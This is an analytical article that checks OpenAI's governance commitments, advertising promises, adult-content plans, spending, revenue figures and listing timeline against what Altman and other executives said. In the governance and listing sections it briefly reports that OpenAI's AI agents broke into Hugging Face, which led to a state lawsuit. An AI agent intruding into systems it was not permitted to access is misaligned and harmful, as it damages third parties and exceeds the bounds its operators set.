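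The warrant would narrow that gap, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its terms or the size of the old caps. The gap would also be smaller if other investors' caps grew as Microsoft's did. After ten 20% increases, the $300 billion would grow to about $1.9 trillion, leaving the nonprofit $3.1 trillion of the $5 trillion. OpenAI had therefore given away part of the nonprofit's claim well before 2025.

Critics also doubt that the foundation can use the powers it kept. 80,000 Hours described the safety committee as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. At the trial, Taylor said that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The foundation's board grew to eleven members during 2026, and nine of them also sit on the board of the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, noted that OpenAI appointed a second separate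 director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The site called this the bare minimum, though it was what OpenAI had agreed to do.

The same site raised a harder problem about conflicts of interest. It reported that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and that Altman, Brockman and another director held shares in Cerebras. The 2019 rules barred directors with a stake in OpenAI from voting on certain conflicts. The memorandum requires a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI hasn't published one, so outsiders can't tell whether the three men took part in the decision.

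The business's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, includes a duty to consider only the mission on safety matters. That duty is easier to enforce than a word in a mission statement, which weakens a common criticism. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither the foundation's mission nor the business's mentions it.

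On balance, the mission has much more protection than Altman's original plan would have given it, but less than OpenAI promised in 2019. The way the terms changed is evidence of OpenAI's intentions. The cap and the AGI clause limited what investors could earn, and OpenAI loosened or removed them through negotiations in which only the nonprofit's board represented the public. Most of that board also ran the business. Where outside officials represented the public, the nonprofit kept more of its power. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes", and it says that the new one lets it raise the money the mission needs. Both points are fair, but they also mean readers should expect OpenAI to renegotiate any term that keeps it from raising a large amount of capital.

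### What binds OpenAI now

| Commitment | Where it is written | How it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The foundation appoints the business's directors | Class N stock and both states' conditions | The foundation's board can give up the stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The business's certificate of incorporation and both states' conditions | OpenAI could amend the certificate, but would risk a lawsuit from either state |
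| The safety committee can halt releases | A board resolution, a private contract and both states' conditions | The foundation must tell California before any major change to the committee's authority |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is closer to AGI | The charter | OpenAI must publish the charter, but the pledge is not in the certificate |
| Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 and its revenue share through 2030 | A private contract | The two companies can renegotiate whenever they both want to |
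| Investors' returns have a limit | Contracts of the old capped-profit company | OpenAI abolished it in October 2025 |

The memorandum is fairly durable, because neither OpenAI nor California can end it without the other's written consent. The charter's pledge to step aside for another project is much less secure. An article on index.vn noted that the principles Altman published in April 2026 omit it. In September the charter on OpenAI's website still included the pledge, but OpenAI had given little sign of how it would decide when to act on it.

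These terms also depend on officials who are willing to enforce them. In November 2026 Bonta sued both the foundation and the business after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. He relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. A stock listing could also affect the foundation's powers, because OpenAI could either keep the Class N stock as it is or ask the foundation to accept weaker rights so that the shares appeal to more buyers. If it asked for weaker rights, it would have to tell Bonta three weeks before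 the foundation agreed.

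## Comparing product promises with products, from advertising to adult content

Most of what Altman says about products is never written into a contract, but anyone with a ChatGPT account can compare it with what OpenAI sells. The comparison is fullest for advertising, because he discussed it publicly at least six times before the company ran its first ad.

### Altman on advertising, 2023 to 2025

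The earliest of these statements is also the clearest about when Altman would accept ads. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever use ads to earn its investors a return. "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said he could imagine OpenAI wanting to serve people for whom "there's no other model that works", but that he really liked subscriptions.

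Minutes earlier, Senator Jon Ossoff had warned Altman that companies that make money from screen time design their products to hold children's attention. To reassure him, Altman said that OpenAI tried not to maximise engagement and did not have an advertising-based model. He added that the company was so short of chips that "the less people use our products, the better".

In March 2024 Altman told Lex Fridman, "I kind of hate ads just as an aesthetic choice." The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* also records him calling advertising a "momentary industry" that the early internet had needed. He liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers weren't influencing its answers, and he worried about a future chatbot that steered people towards products or holiday destinations. He thought OpenAI could have "a great business that pays for our compute needs without ads". When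 Fridman said he didn't want to throw out ads completely, Altman replied, "I'm not saying that," and explained that he only had a bias against them.

He was harsher about ads at Harvard that spring. He said they put a company's incentives out of line with its users', and called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and ads a "last resort". He preferred that rich people pay for ChatGPT so others could use it free, and promised to make the free version much better.

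Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) quotes these remarks but wrongly dates the talk to October 2024. A listing of the recording, starthere.co's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*, gives the date as May 1, 2024, which was a Wednesday. Two other sources match parts of that date. Josephy and Ravi, in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, put the event in Harvard's Memorial Church on Wednesday, and HKS Student Policy Review's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* gives May 1 as the day of his visit. OpenAI therefore announced ads about 20 months after the talk, not 15.

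Some critics have conflated the two 2024 appearances. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote that Altman hated the idea of combining ads with AI as "an aesthetic choice", but he used that phrase in the Fridman interview about ads in general. Someone who dislikes ads in general may change his mind when he sees better ones, as Altman later did. His Harvard objection to mixing ads with AI is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's business, because OpenAI now mixes the two.

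By March 2025 Altman had softened on advertising. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, told him that serving billions of consumers meant advertising. Altman replied, "I hope not. I'm not opposed." He was more excited about charging a lot for an AI software engineer than about "making some number of dimes" from ads. He also liked the idea of OpenAI taking a fee of around 2% when people bought something they had found through ChatGPT's research tool, as long as it never took money to change what the tool recommended. He wouldn't say what OpenAI would never do, because he didn't know.

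In June, Altman said of advertising on OpenAI's podcast, "I'm not totally against it," and mentioned that he had bought things from Instagram ads. The Keyword's *Sam Altman says OpenAI may explore ads in ChatGPT* reported that he was "no longer ruling out ads", though he hadn't ruled them out in 2023 or 2024 either. In October he told Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, that he loved Instagram's ads and that they had made him think "maybe ads don't always suck". He expected that OpenAI could make "some cool ad product" that left users better off, but he had no ad model yet. Thompson had just praised Instagram's ads, and Altman has admitted to being a people-pleaser, but he wasn't only agreeing with his host, since he had made the same point in June.

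Altman's feelings about ads changed a lot in those 29 months, but he kept the option of selling them open, and from 2024 he consistently objected to letting advertisers influence answers.

### How the advertising business grew

OpenAI announced its advertising plan on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The post, by Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, included a mock-up of a labelled hot sauce ad beneath ChatGPT's recipe suggestions for a Mexican dinner party.

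The pilot began in the United States in February and reached $100 million in annualized revenue within about six weeks. In May OpenAI opened Ads Manager, which lets small businesses buy ads without a salesperson or an agency. By August 31 the ad business had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, with tens of thousands of advertisers, and was running ads in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

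Judging how much OpenAI depends on ads requires comparing its ad revenue with its total revenue, measured in the same way and at about the same time. The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue* relays a report of the total at the end of February, and Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) has a report from mid-August.

| Period in 2026 | Ads, annualized | All revenue, annualized | Share from ads |
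| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February and March | $100 million | $25 billion | 0.4% |
| August | $1 billion | about $40 billion | about 2.5% |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | at least $40 billion, if sales had not fallen | 5% or less |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | at least $40 billion, if sales had not fallen | 7.5% or less |

Friar gave the last two advertising figures at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure probably makes the ad business look stronger than it is. It equals about $8.2 million a day, which OpenAI could reach during a few days of holiday shopping without coming close to it in January. Dividing it by the $35 billion that OpenAI projects for all of 2026 would also be a mistake, because that total includes months when the company sold few ads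 or none.

It is less clear how well the ads work for the businesses that buy them. A few days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI cited an online shop whose ads had brought in three times what they cost over 28 days, but it would naturally pick a good example. The growth in the autumn is better evidence, though some of it may have come from new advertisers trying ChatGPT once.

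### Checking the promised limits

In January, OpenAI promised several limits on its ads. Most of the evidence on whether it has kept to them comes from the August announcement, in which the company cited its own measures of trust but no outside audit.

| Promise in January 2026 | What is known since |
| --- | --- |
| Ads are labelled and separate from answers | OpenAI says it has kept this, and any user who sees ads can check |
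| Ads do not influence answers | OpenAI says it has kept this, but outsiders would need a large test to find out |
| OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells user data to them | OpenAI says advertisers don't get private conversations, but it now draws on more of a user's ChatGPT activity to choose ads |
| No ads for users under 18 | OpenAI promised this for the test and did not repeat it in August |
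| No ads near health, mental health or politics | OpenAI promised this for the test and did not repeat it in August |
| No ads on Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise plans | OpenAI appears to have kept this |

The promise about answers matters most because Altman has made it most consistently. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. Altman called them deceptive and said that OpenAI's most important advertising rule forbade what they showed, as PPC Land's *Sam Altman calls Anthropic's Super Bowl ads dishonest in live interview* reported. "We are not stupid," he said in the same interview, transcribed by StationLM, and people would "rightfully stop using the product" if OpenAI behaved that way. He had told Thompson in October that trust in ChatGPT would "fall precipitously" if OpenAI gave users anything less than its best answer.

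That is a good argument against crude bias, which users would notice, but a weaker one against subtle bias. If ChatGPT recommended a hotel chain in 10% of relevant answers before the chain bought ads and in 12% afterwards, no single user could tell. Researchers could detect the change by asking the same travel questions before and after the chain began advertising and comparing it with chains that never advertised. They would need about 4,000 answers from each period to do this reliably.

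OpenAI's privacy promise was that it would not give conversations to advertisers, but it never ruled out using them to choose ads. In January it planned "to start" by matching ads to the current conversation. By August its system could also draw on a user's "broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings. OpenAI had said in January that users could turn personalisation off, which gave attentive readers some warning of this change.

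One reported limit on OpenAI's ad tracking, which was never among its published principles, has not lasted. Tubefilter wrote in January that OpenAI would reportedly not track users' purchases as YouTube and Facebook do, and would give advertisers only general figures such as views and clicks. By August OpenAI was calling two tracking tools, Pixel and Conversions API, "important foundations" of its ad business. A pixel is code on a shop's website that reports what visitors do there, including what they buy. OpenAI can use one without selling anybody's conversations, so it has not broken its written promise. But users who relied on the early reports would have underestimated how much OpenAI would learn about their shopping.

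OpenAI qualified its limits on both minors and sensitive topics with the words "during our test", which are easy to miss. By August, it was describing ChatGPT Ads as a global platform. It may well still apply the limits, since it has good legal and commercial reasons to. But a promise about a test doesn't bind the company once the test is over, so parents are better off checking its current advertising rules than relying on the January post.

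The wording on minors also allows for mistakes. OpenAI promised not to show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts are under 18. Suppose 20 million minors use the free version without giving their age, and OpenAI's system recognises 90% of them. The other two million could see ads without OpenAI breaking its promise.

OpenAI said that its four more expensive plans "will not include ads", without saying for how long. It used "always" only for a weaker promise to offer some way of avoiding ads, including an ad-free paid plan. It would still be keeping this weaker promise if it put ads on the $20 Plus plan but not on Pro.

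OpenAI also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In 2023, Altman could reassure Ossoff that the company had no financial reason to keep people, including children, using the product longer. Now every extra conversation on the free version is another chance to show an ad, so users have to rely on OpenAI to keep its promise despite that incentive.

### Whether Altman reversed himself

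Critics treated the January announcement as a betrayal. Tubefilter saw a "significant discrepancy" between it and Altman's Harvard talk, and DT Next's opinion piece *For whose sake* called OpenAI's choice "very cynical". Altman changed his mind about ads, but whether he broke his word depends on what he committed to when he called them a "last resort".

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have tried the alternatives first and found that they didn't work, but it had not done so. It had sold Go, its $8 plan, abroad since August 2025, but it launched Go in the United States on the same day it announced ads there, so it could not yet know how many Americans would pay $8. Three months earlier, Altman had agreed that fees on purchases seemed "a clear win". Subscriptions and other sales were also growing quickly. By The Standard's figures, annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025,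 before OpenAI had sold any ads.

The condition Altman gave the Senate in 2023 was easier to meet, because it concerned only people whom no other business model could serve. Most of ChatGPT's billion weekly users are on the free version or Go, according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. But OpenAI had already served the free users for three years without ads, using money from investors and paying customers, so ads were not the only way to reach them.

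Ads may have been the only affordable way to offer free users the best models. Altman told Thompson in March 2025 that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival whose free product included a leading model, had made him rethink what free users should get. He said they would get GPT-5. A better free version costs more to run, and OpenAI said in January that ads would allow "fewer usage limits".

That argument doesn't work as well for Go subscribers, who pay and still see ads. OpenAI could reply that ads help keep the price at $8, but subscriptions evidently work for these customers.

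Altman's condition was therefore at best partly met. He had expressed a preference and repeatedly declined to rule ads out, so he did not break a promise. But calling ads a "last resort" gave listeners good reason to expect OpenAI to try other options for longer than it did.

Altman may also have known more than he said. The Keyword mentions reports from April 2025, based on internal documents, that pointed to ads in ChatGPT by 2026. If those reports were right, OpenAI was already expecting ad revenue when Altman told Thompson that October that he had no ad model. Both can be true, because a company can forecast ad revenue before anyone has designed an ad. Still, a listener would have learned more about OpenAI's plans from the leaked forecast than from Altman's description of his own taste.

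### Access or financial need

OpenAI says it sells ads so that people who can't or won't pay can still use good AI. Its critics point to its projected losses, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to OpenAI's wish to diversify its revenue before a stock listing. Bloomberg reported that Friar combined both arguments in Davos, where she said OpenAI had to "create a strong business model" to bring AI to more people.

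OpenAI started running ads in the United States, where advertisers pay well, and Tubefilter reported that it was asking $60 for every 1,000 views, three times Meta's average. If access were its only reason for running ads, it would probably have started where the fewest people can afford a subscription. But it also keeps ads away from health questions, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted only money, since drug companies and clinics would presumably pay a lot to appear beside them.

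Ads also pay for less access than the size of the ad business suggests. In August, they were bringing in about $1 a year per weekly user, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. At $60 per 1,000 views, each view earns six cents, so a free user would have to see about 133 ads a month to bring in as much as a Go subscriber. Altman told Thompson that no ad model could cover the cost of people using Sora, OpenAI's video app, to make joke videos for a few friends.

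Financial need explains the timing better. OpenAI had wanted wide access since ChatGPT came out and had managed without ads, and the main change by early 2026 was the size of its bills. Need may also explain why the ad business expanded so fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reported that the company fell short of its internal goals for the first quarter of 2026. That was too late to have influenced the January decision, but it could have influenced the opening of Ads Manager in May.

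Widening access could still be a sincere reason for how OpenAI uses the money. OpenAI could support its account by publishing the free version's usage limits from before the pilot alongside the current ones. If the limits have loosened a lot while annualized ad revenue grew thirtyfold, free users have had a real share of the benefit; otherwise, most of the money has gone elsewhere.

### The "sexbot" remark and the plan for erotica

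Altman's statements about sexual content show how easily a critic can say he went back on a denial without checking what he had denied. In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him for a decision that had been good for the world but bad for winning. He said OpenAI passed up features that would make ChatGPT grow faster or hold people's attention longer, because it wanted to stay on its users' side. Asked for an example, he said, "we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Musk's xAI had given its chatbot, Grok, a flirtatious animated companion the month before.

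On October 14 Altman wrote on X that in December, once OpenAI had better age checks, it would allow more adult content, including "erotica for verified adults". Many people took this as a reversal of what he had told Abram.

His words to Abram were much narrower than that. He was talking about an avatar, a character with a face and a personality that OpenAI would design to be sexual. OpenAI could let adults ask ChatGPT for erotica without creating any such character. He was also describing ChatGPT as it was that August, and by saying "yet" he left the future open, so the October plan didn't contradict him.

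It fits less well with the reason he gave. If OpenAI avoided a sexual avatar because it would keep people in ChatGPT to their detriment, erotica might do the same, particularly for lonely users. Altman answered that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was "not the elected moral police of the world". That position is reasonable, and he could hold it while refusing to design a product that seduces its users. But he would need to explain why erotica is a service to adults if a sexual avatar is a trick to hold their attention, and the two are hard to distinguish when a chatbot writes erotica in the first person.

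OpenAI did not launch the feature in December as planned. It moved the launch to early 2026, then delayed it again. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. Anyone who said in October that Altman had gone back on his August remark was relying on a product that OpenAI had not released and would shelve five months later.

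The October post was easier to check than the August remark, because Altman had named a month, a type of content and a group of users. It was a plan, so the missed date doesn't show that he was insincere when he announced it. The August remark is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up very little by not having built a sexual avatar yet, and within ten weeks Altman announced a different product to meet some of the same demand.

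## Comparing financial claims with spending, revenue and the stock listing

OpenAI's spending is often better evidence of what it wants than its decision to leave out a sexual avatar, because ordering hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute costs it far more. But a reader first has to work out whose money it is, over how many years the company will spend it, and whether anyone is obliged to spend it.

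### Burning $50 billion a year

In spring 2024 Ravi Belani, a lecturer at Stanford University, asked Altman on stage whether he was concerned that OpenAI had burned $520 million the year before. Altman replied that some "more business-minded person" at OpenAI was probably worried about that. Whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, he said, "I don't care. I genuinely don't."

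He attached two conditions, according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). OpenAI had to be on course to create "way more value for society" than it burned, and it had to "figure out a way to pay the bills". Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*, quoted the condition about the bills but left out the one about society. (Stanford dates the talk May 1, but Belani mentioned that Altman's birthday, April 22, had been that Monday, so Altman probably spoke a week earlier.)

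Altman was stating a preference, and his condition about the bills makes it less reckless than it sounds in the headline. He would accept huge losses as long as someone would fund them, and investors have. His condition about value to society is nearly impossible to test, because he didn't say how he would measure that value or when he expected it.

His $50 billion figure probably sounded like an exaggeration at the time, but OpenAI now expects to burn more than that. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relayed a Financial Times report on a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026. The company projected negative free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, or about $56 billion a year. Altman's claim to be indifferent to large losses is therefore one of his better-supported statements.

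### From "trillions" to $1.4 trillion

In August 2025 Altman told reporters at a dinner that OpenAI would soon be spending "trillions of dollars" on building data centers. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that he also said the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. His spending forecast had no date or exact amount, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

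In early November, Fortune reported an exchange on the BG2 podcast between Altman and Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned OpenAI shares. Gerstner asked about the gap between OpenAI's reported revenue of $13 billion and its $1.4 trillion in compute commitments. Altman replied, "First of all, we're doing well more revenue than that," then offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares and added, "enough".

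Altman went on to predict steep revenue growth and a successful consumer device business. But his offer to find a buyer was a poor answer because it showed only that other investors were optimistic about OpenAI, and he had said at the August dinner that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI.

In a November 6 post on X, which Bajwa reported for Reuters, Altman said that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, or about 13 times $13 billion.

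The ratio is alarming, but it compares future spending with past revenue, so it is more useful as a measure of how fast OpenAI has to grow. If revenue doubled every year from $13 billion, it would pass $175 billion in the fourth year.

In a critical letter to Altman in January, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, allowed for growth by assuming revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years. That adds up to $1.1 trillion, which leaves OpenAI $300 billion short. She left out 2026 and 2027, when OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion and $60 billion. Including them cuts the gap to $210 billion, although OpenAI would still have to pay its staff and cover other costs.

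Her answer also depends heavily on the assumption that revenue stays flat after 2029. If revenue grew by 20% a year instead, OpenAI would take in about $280 billion more than the $1.4 trillion. Neither assumption is absurd, so the arithmetic alone can't show whether Altman's plan was affordable.

### Contracts, options and ambitions

The $1.4 trillion combines purchase contracts, "up to" agreements and ambitions. OpenAI has to honour or renegotiate the contracts, but it can take less than the maximum under an "up to" agreement and can drop an ambition without announcing it.

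| Announced item | How firm it is |
| --- | --- |
| $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services (2025) | A purchase commitment, which the two companies could renegotiate |
| $300 billion of Oracle cloud services (2025) | A purchase commitment |
| At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (2025) | A purchase that relied largely on a planned $100 billion investment by Nvidia |
| Up to about 8 gigawatts at a site in Pike County, Ohio (2026) | A maximum, with the first 0.8 gigawatts expected by 2028 |
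| "Trillions" for data centers (2025) | An ambition with no date |

The Microsoft and Oracle commitments come to $550 billion, or 39% of the total. OpenAI has other contracts, but outsiders can't see most of the terms on cancellation or delay.

Even a firm purchase may not use much of OpenAI's own money. Suppose Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, pays $10 billion for new OpenAI shares and OpenAI spends that money on Nvidia chips. OpenAI gets the chips without spending the cash it already had, though its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. The purchase is then at least as much evidence of Nvidia's confidence in OpenAI as of OpenAI's confidence in itself.

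Nvidia's planned investment also shows why announcements need checking later. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) listed $30 billion from Nvidia in a new funding round, less than a third of the amount in the earlier plan. Nvidia has since taken on risk in another way. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that it will back the first phase of the Ohio project with as much as $105 billion. Warren cited a report that other partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI, which had comparatively little debt of its own.

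### A cut that was smaller than it looked

Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported that OpenAI began telling investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Telecomlive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion* subtracted this from the earlier figure of $1.4 trillion, but that figure covered eight years, until about 2033. Spread evenly, it would have come to $875 billion by the end of 2030, which would make the cut about $275 billion. If OpenAI had always planned to spend more in the later years, the cut was smaller.

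In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported that a new projection of $750 billion by 2030 had replaced the February figure. The presentation that Stan described put it at $856 billion, almost back to the original pace. Stan warned that the February figure was for compute and the July one for "computing power and infrastructure", so some of the increase may come from a broader definition.

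OpenAI's projected cash burn fell over the same summer, from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI had also raised its forecast for 2030 revenue from $280 billion in February to $350 billion.

OpenAI may have chosen the February figure partly to reassure investors, who wanted spending tied to revenue as it closed a funding round. Or it may really have become more cautious, then changed its mind as sales picked up. Internal budgets from January and February would help show which explanation is right. In either case, OpenAI's demand for compute has changed less than the headlines suggest.

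### The argument over government backing

On November 5, 2025, Friar suggested in a public interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, to help finance the chips in AI data centers. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment".

Altman contradicted her the next day. In the post that gave the $1.4 trillion figure, he wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that if the company got things wrong and couldn't fix them, "we should fail". He made an exception for chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. The technology site CIOL quotes him saying that this was different from guaranteeing "private-benefit datacenter buildouts". The Decoder reported that he also thought governments could build their own data centers, with low-interest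 loans, if the public got the benefit.

OpenAI's letters to the White House, which Warren quoted, are consistent with Altman's denial only under a narrow reading of that denial. In March 2025 the company asked for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. On October 27, ten days before Altman's post, it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers. It also proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid components that data centers need.

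Altman's exact words were accurate, because a tax credit is not a guarantee and the October loan guarantees were for manufacturers. But OpenAI did want public money for its data centers, so his statement could mislead. His Senate answer about having no equity could mislead in the same way.

The dispute is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI doubted its own plans, because even a company certain of success would want a guarantee that let it pay less interest. If a guarantee lowered the rate on $100 billion of loans from 8% to 5%, the borrower would save $3 billion a year.

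### Revenue claims and the figures since

Altman and Gerstner were both right about OpenAI's revenue, because Altman was describing the annual pace and Gerstner the year's total. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Telecomlive, so Gerstner's $13 billion was almost exactly right. Only $4.3 billion of that came in the first half, which leaves $8.8 billion for the second half, an annual pace of $17.6 billion. Altman's "well more" than $13 billion was therefore a fair description of the pace when he spoke.

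In his November post, Altman also predicted that OpenAI would end the year with more than $20 billion in annualized revenue. This was a safe forecast, with less than two months of the year left, and Friar later confirmed it. The Decoder described the figure as "$20 billion in annual revenue", which is over 50% more than OpenAI earned in 2025.

These are the figures reported for 2026:

| Period in 2026 | Revenue |
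| --- | --- |
| First quarter | about $5.7 billion, calculated from the growth reported for the second quarter |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $10 billion |
| End of November | about $50 billion, annualized |

The second-quarter figure comes from 金融界's *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工：公司最迟将于2027年上市* (2026), a Chinese report relaying The Wall Street Journal's reporting. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the third-quarter jump to newer models and products for businesses. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that annualized revenue had then not changed in two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections.

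At that pace, OpenAI would take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and $35 billion for the year. That is slightly less than the $36 billion it projected in July, but more than the $30 billion it expected in late 2025.

Altman's most ambitious revenue claim, that annualized revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, can't be settled yet. To get from $35 billion to $200 billion in four years, revenue would have to grow about 55% a year. It grew much faster than that in 2026, although two flat months show that growth can stall with little warning.

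OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so it spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar it earned. The Journal judged that the company was still "far off from profitability", as reported in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Any margin OpenAI makes on reselling compute doesn't yet cover its other costs.

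Losses and cash burn are easy to confuse. Warren cited a net loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025, while Telecomlive put the cash burned in the whole year at $8 billion. Both figures can be right, because a net loss includes some costs that a company doesn't pay in cash, such as shares it gives to employees. A critic can therefore cite the larger figure, or a supporter the smaller one, without saying anything false.

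### The stock listing

In the interview with Gerstner, Altman said he assumed OpenAI would go public "someday", but that it had no date in mind and its board had not decided anything. Reuters had just reported that the company was preparing for a listing in 2026 or 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman said he didn't know why people wrote such reports, but about seven months later OpenAI filed draft papers for a listing. His denial could still have been accurate, since bankers and lawyers can prepare for a listing before a board votes on one.

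When OpenAI announced the confidential filing on June 8, 2026, it said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that filing early gave the company the option to list sooner. Later that month, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027.

On August 19, Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" and could list sooner if business kept going well, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). She called a listing another form of financing and said the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it plenty of room.

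On September 11, Altman gave the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". In November, Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

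### Why OpenAI might have waited

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counted three explanations for the 2027 date: the valuation, the company's readiness and then safety. Stan put Friar's talk to staff before the June reports, but Friar gave it about two months after them. With the order corrected, safety looks like a weaker explanation for the original delay. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. As late as August, Friar tied an earlier listing to how well the business did.

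There were several commercial reasons to wait:

- Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion.
- SpaceX raised $85 billion in its own offering in June, but its shares soon fell sharply. Ma wrote that this was a top consideration for OpenAI at the time.
- Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with $65 billion in annualized revenue at the end of July against a little over $40 billion. Investors comparing two listings might have preferred Anthropic's.
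- OpenAI's revenue chief had just left after eight months in the job.

OpenAI could also wait, because it could still raise money privately. It set out to do so in September, the same month Altman said that going public then would be ill-advised. Demand fell short of what the company wanted, which suggests that a public offering might have disappointed too.

Safety may still explain why Altman ruled out a listing in the last few months of 2026. The break-in and a researcher's resignation had changed the mood by then. He had also told employees that week that OpenAI was considering slowing work on its most advanced AI. A slowdown would be harder to explain to new public shareholders. But safety problems are also business problems, because they bring lawsuits and must be disclosed in a prospectus. A chief executive who cared only about the share price might therefore have made the same decision.

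Altman risked little by giving safety as the reason for the delay, since few people still expected a listing in 2026. He could provide much better evidence in 2027 if OpenAI turned down a good price because it had not met a safety requirement it had named in advance, since the delay would then cost investors money. If OpenAI instead lists as soon as markets improve, with the same safety problems unsolved, the commercial explanation will be more plausible.

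### What spending shows about belief in AGI

OpenAI's spending shows that its leaders mean what they say about needing enormous amounts of compute. The company's costs were about $21 billion in a single quarter, which is more than any company would spend just for appearances.

It is much weaker evidence that they expect AGI. A company that expected only strong demand for better chatbots and coding tools would also want more data centers. In August 2025, Altman complained that he couldn't offer customers models OpenAI already had. In November, he said the company would pay for its commitments through sales to businesses, consumer devices, robotics, scientific uses and selling compute. OpenAI could do most of that without AGI. Fear of rivals is another motive, and Hess reported that OpenAI raised its projection in July to give its models an edge in the competition for compute.

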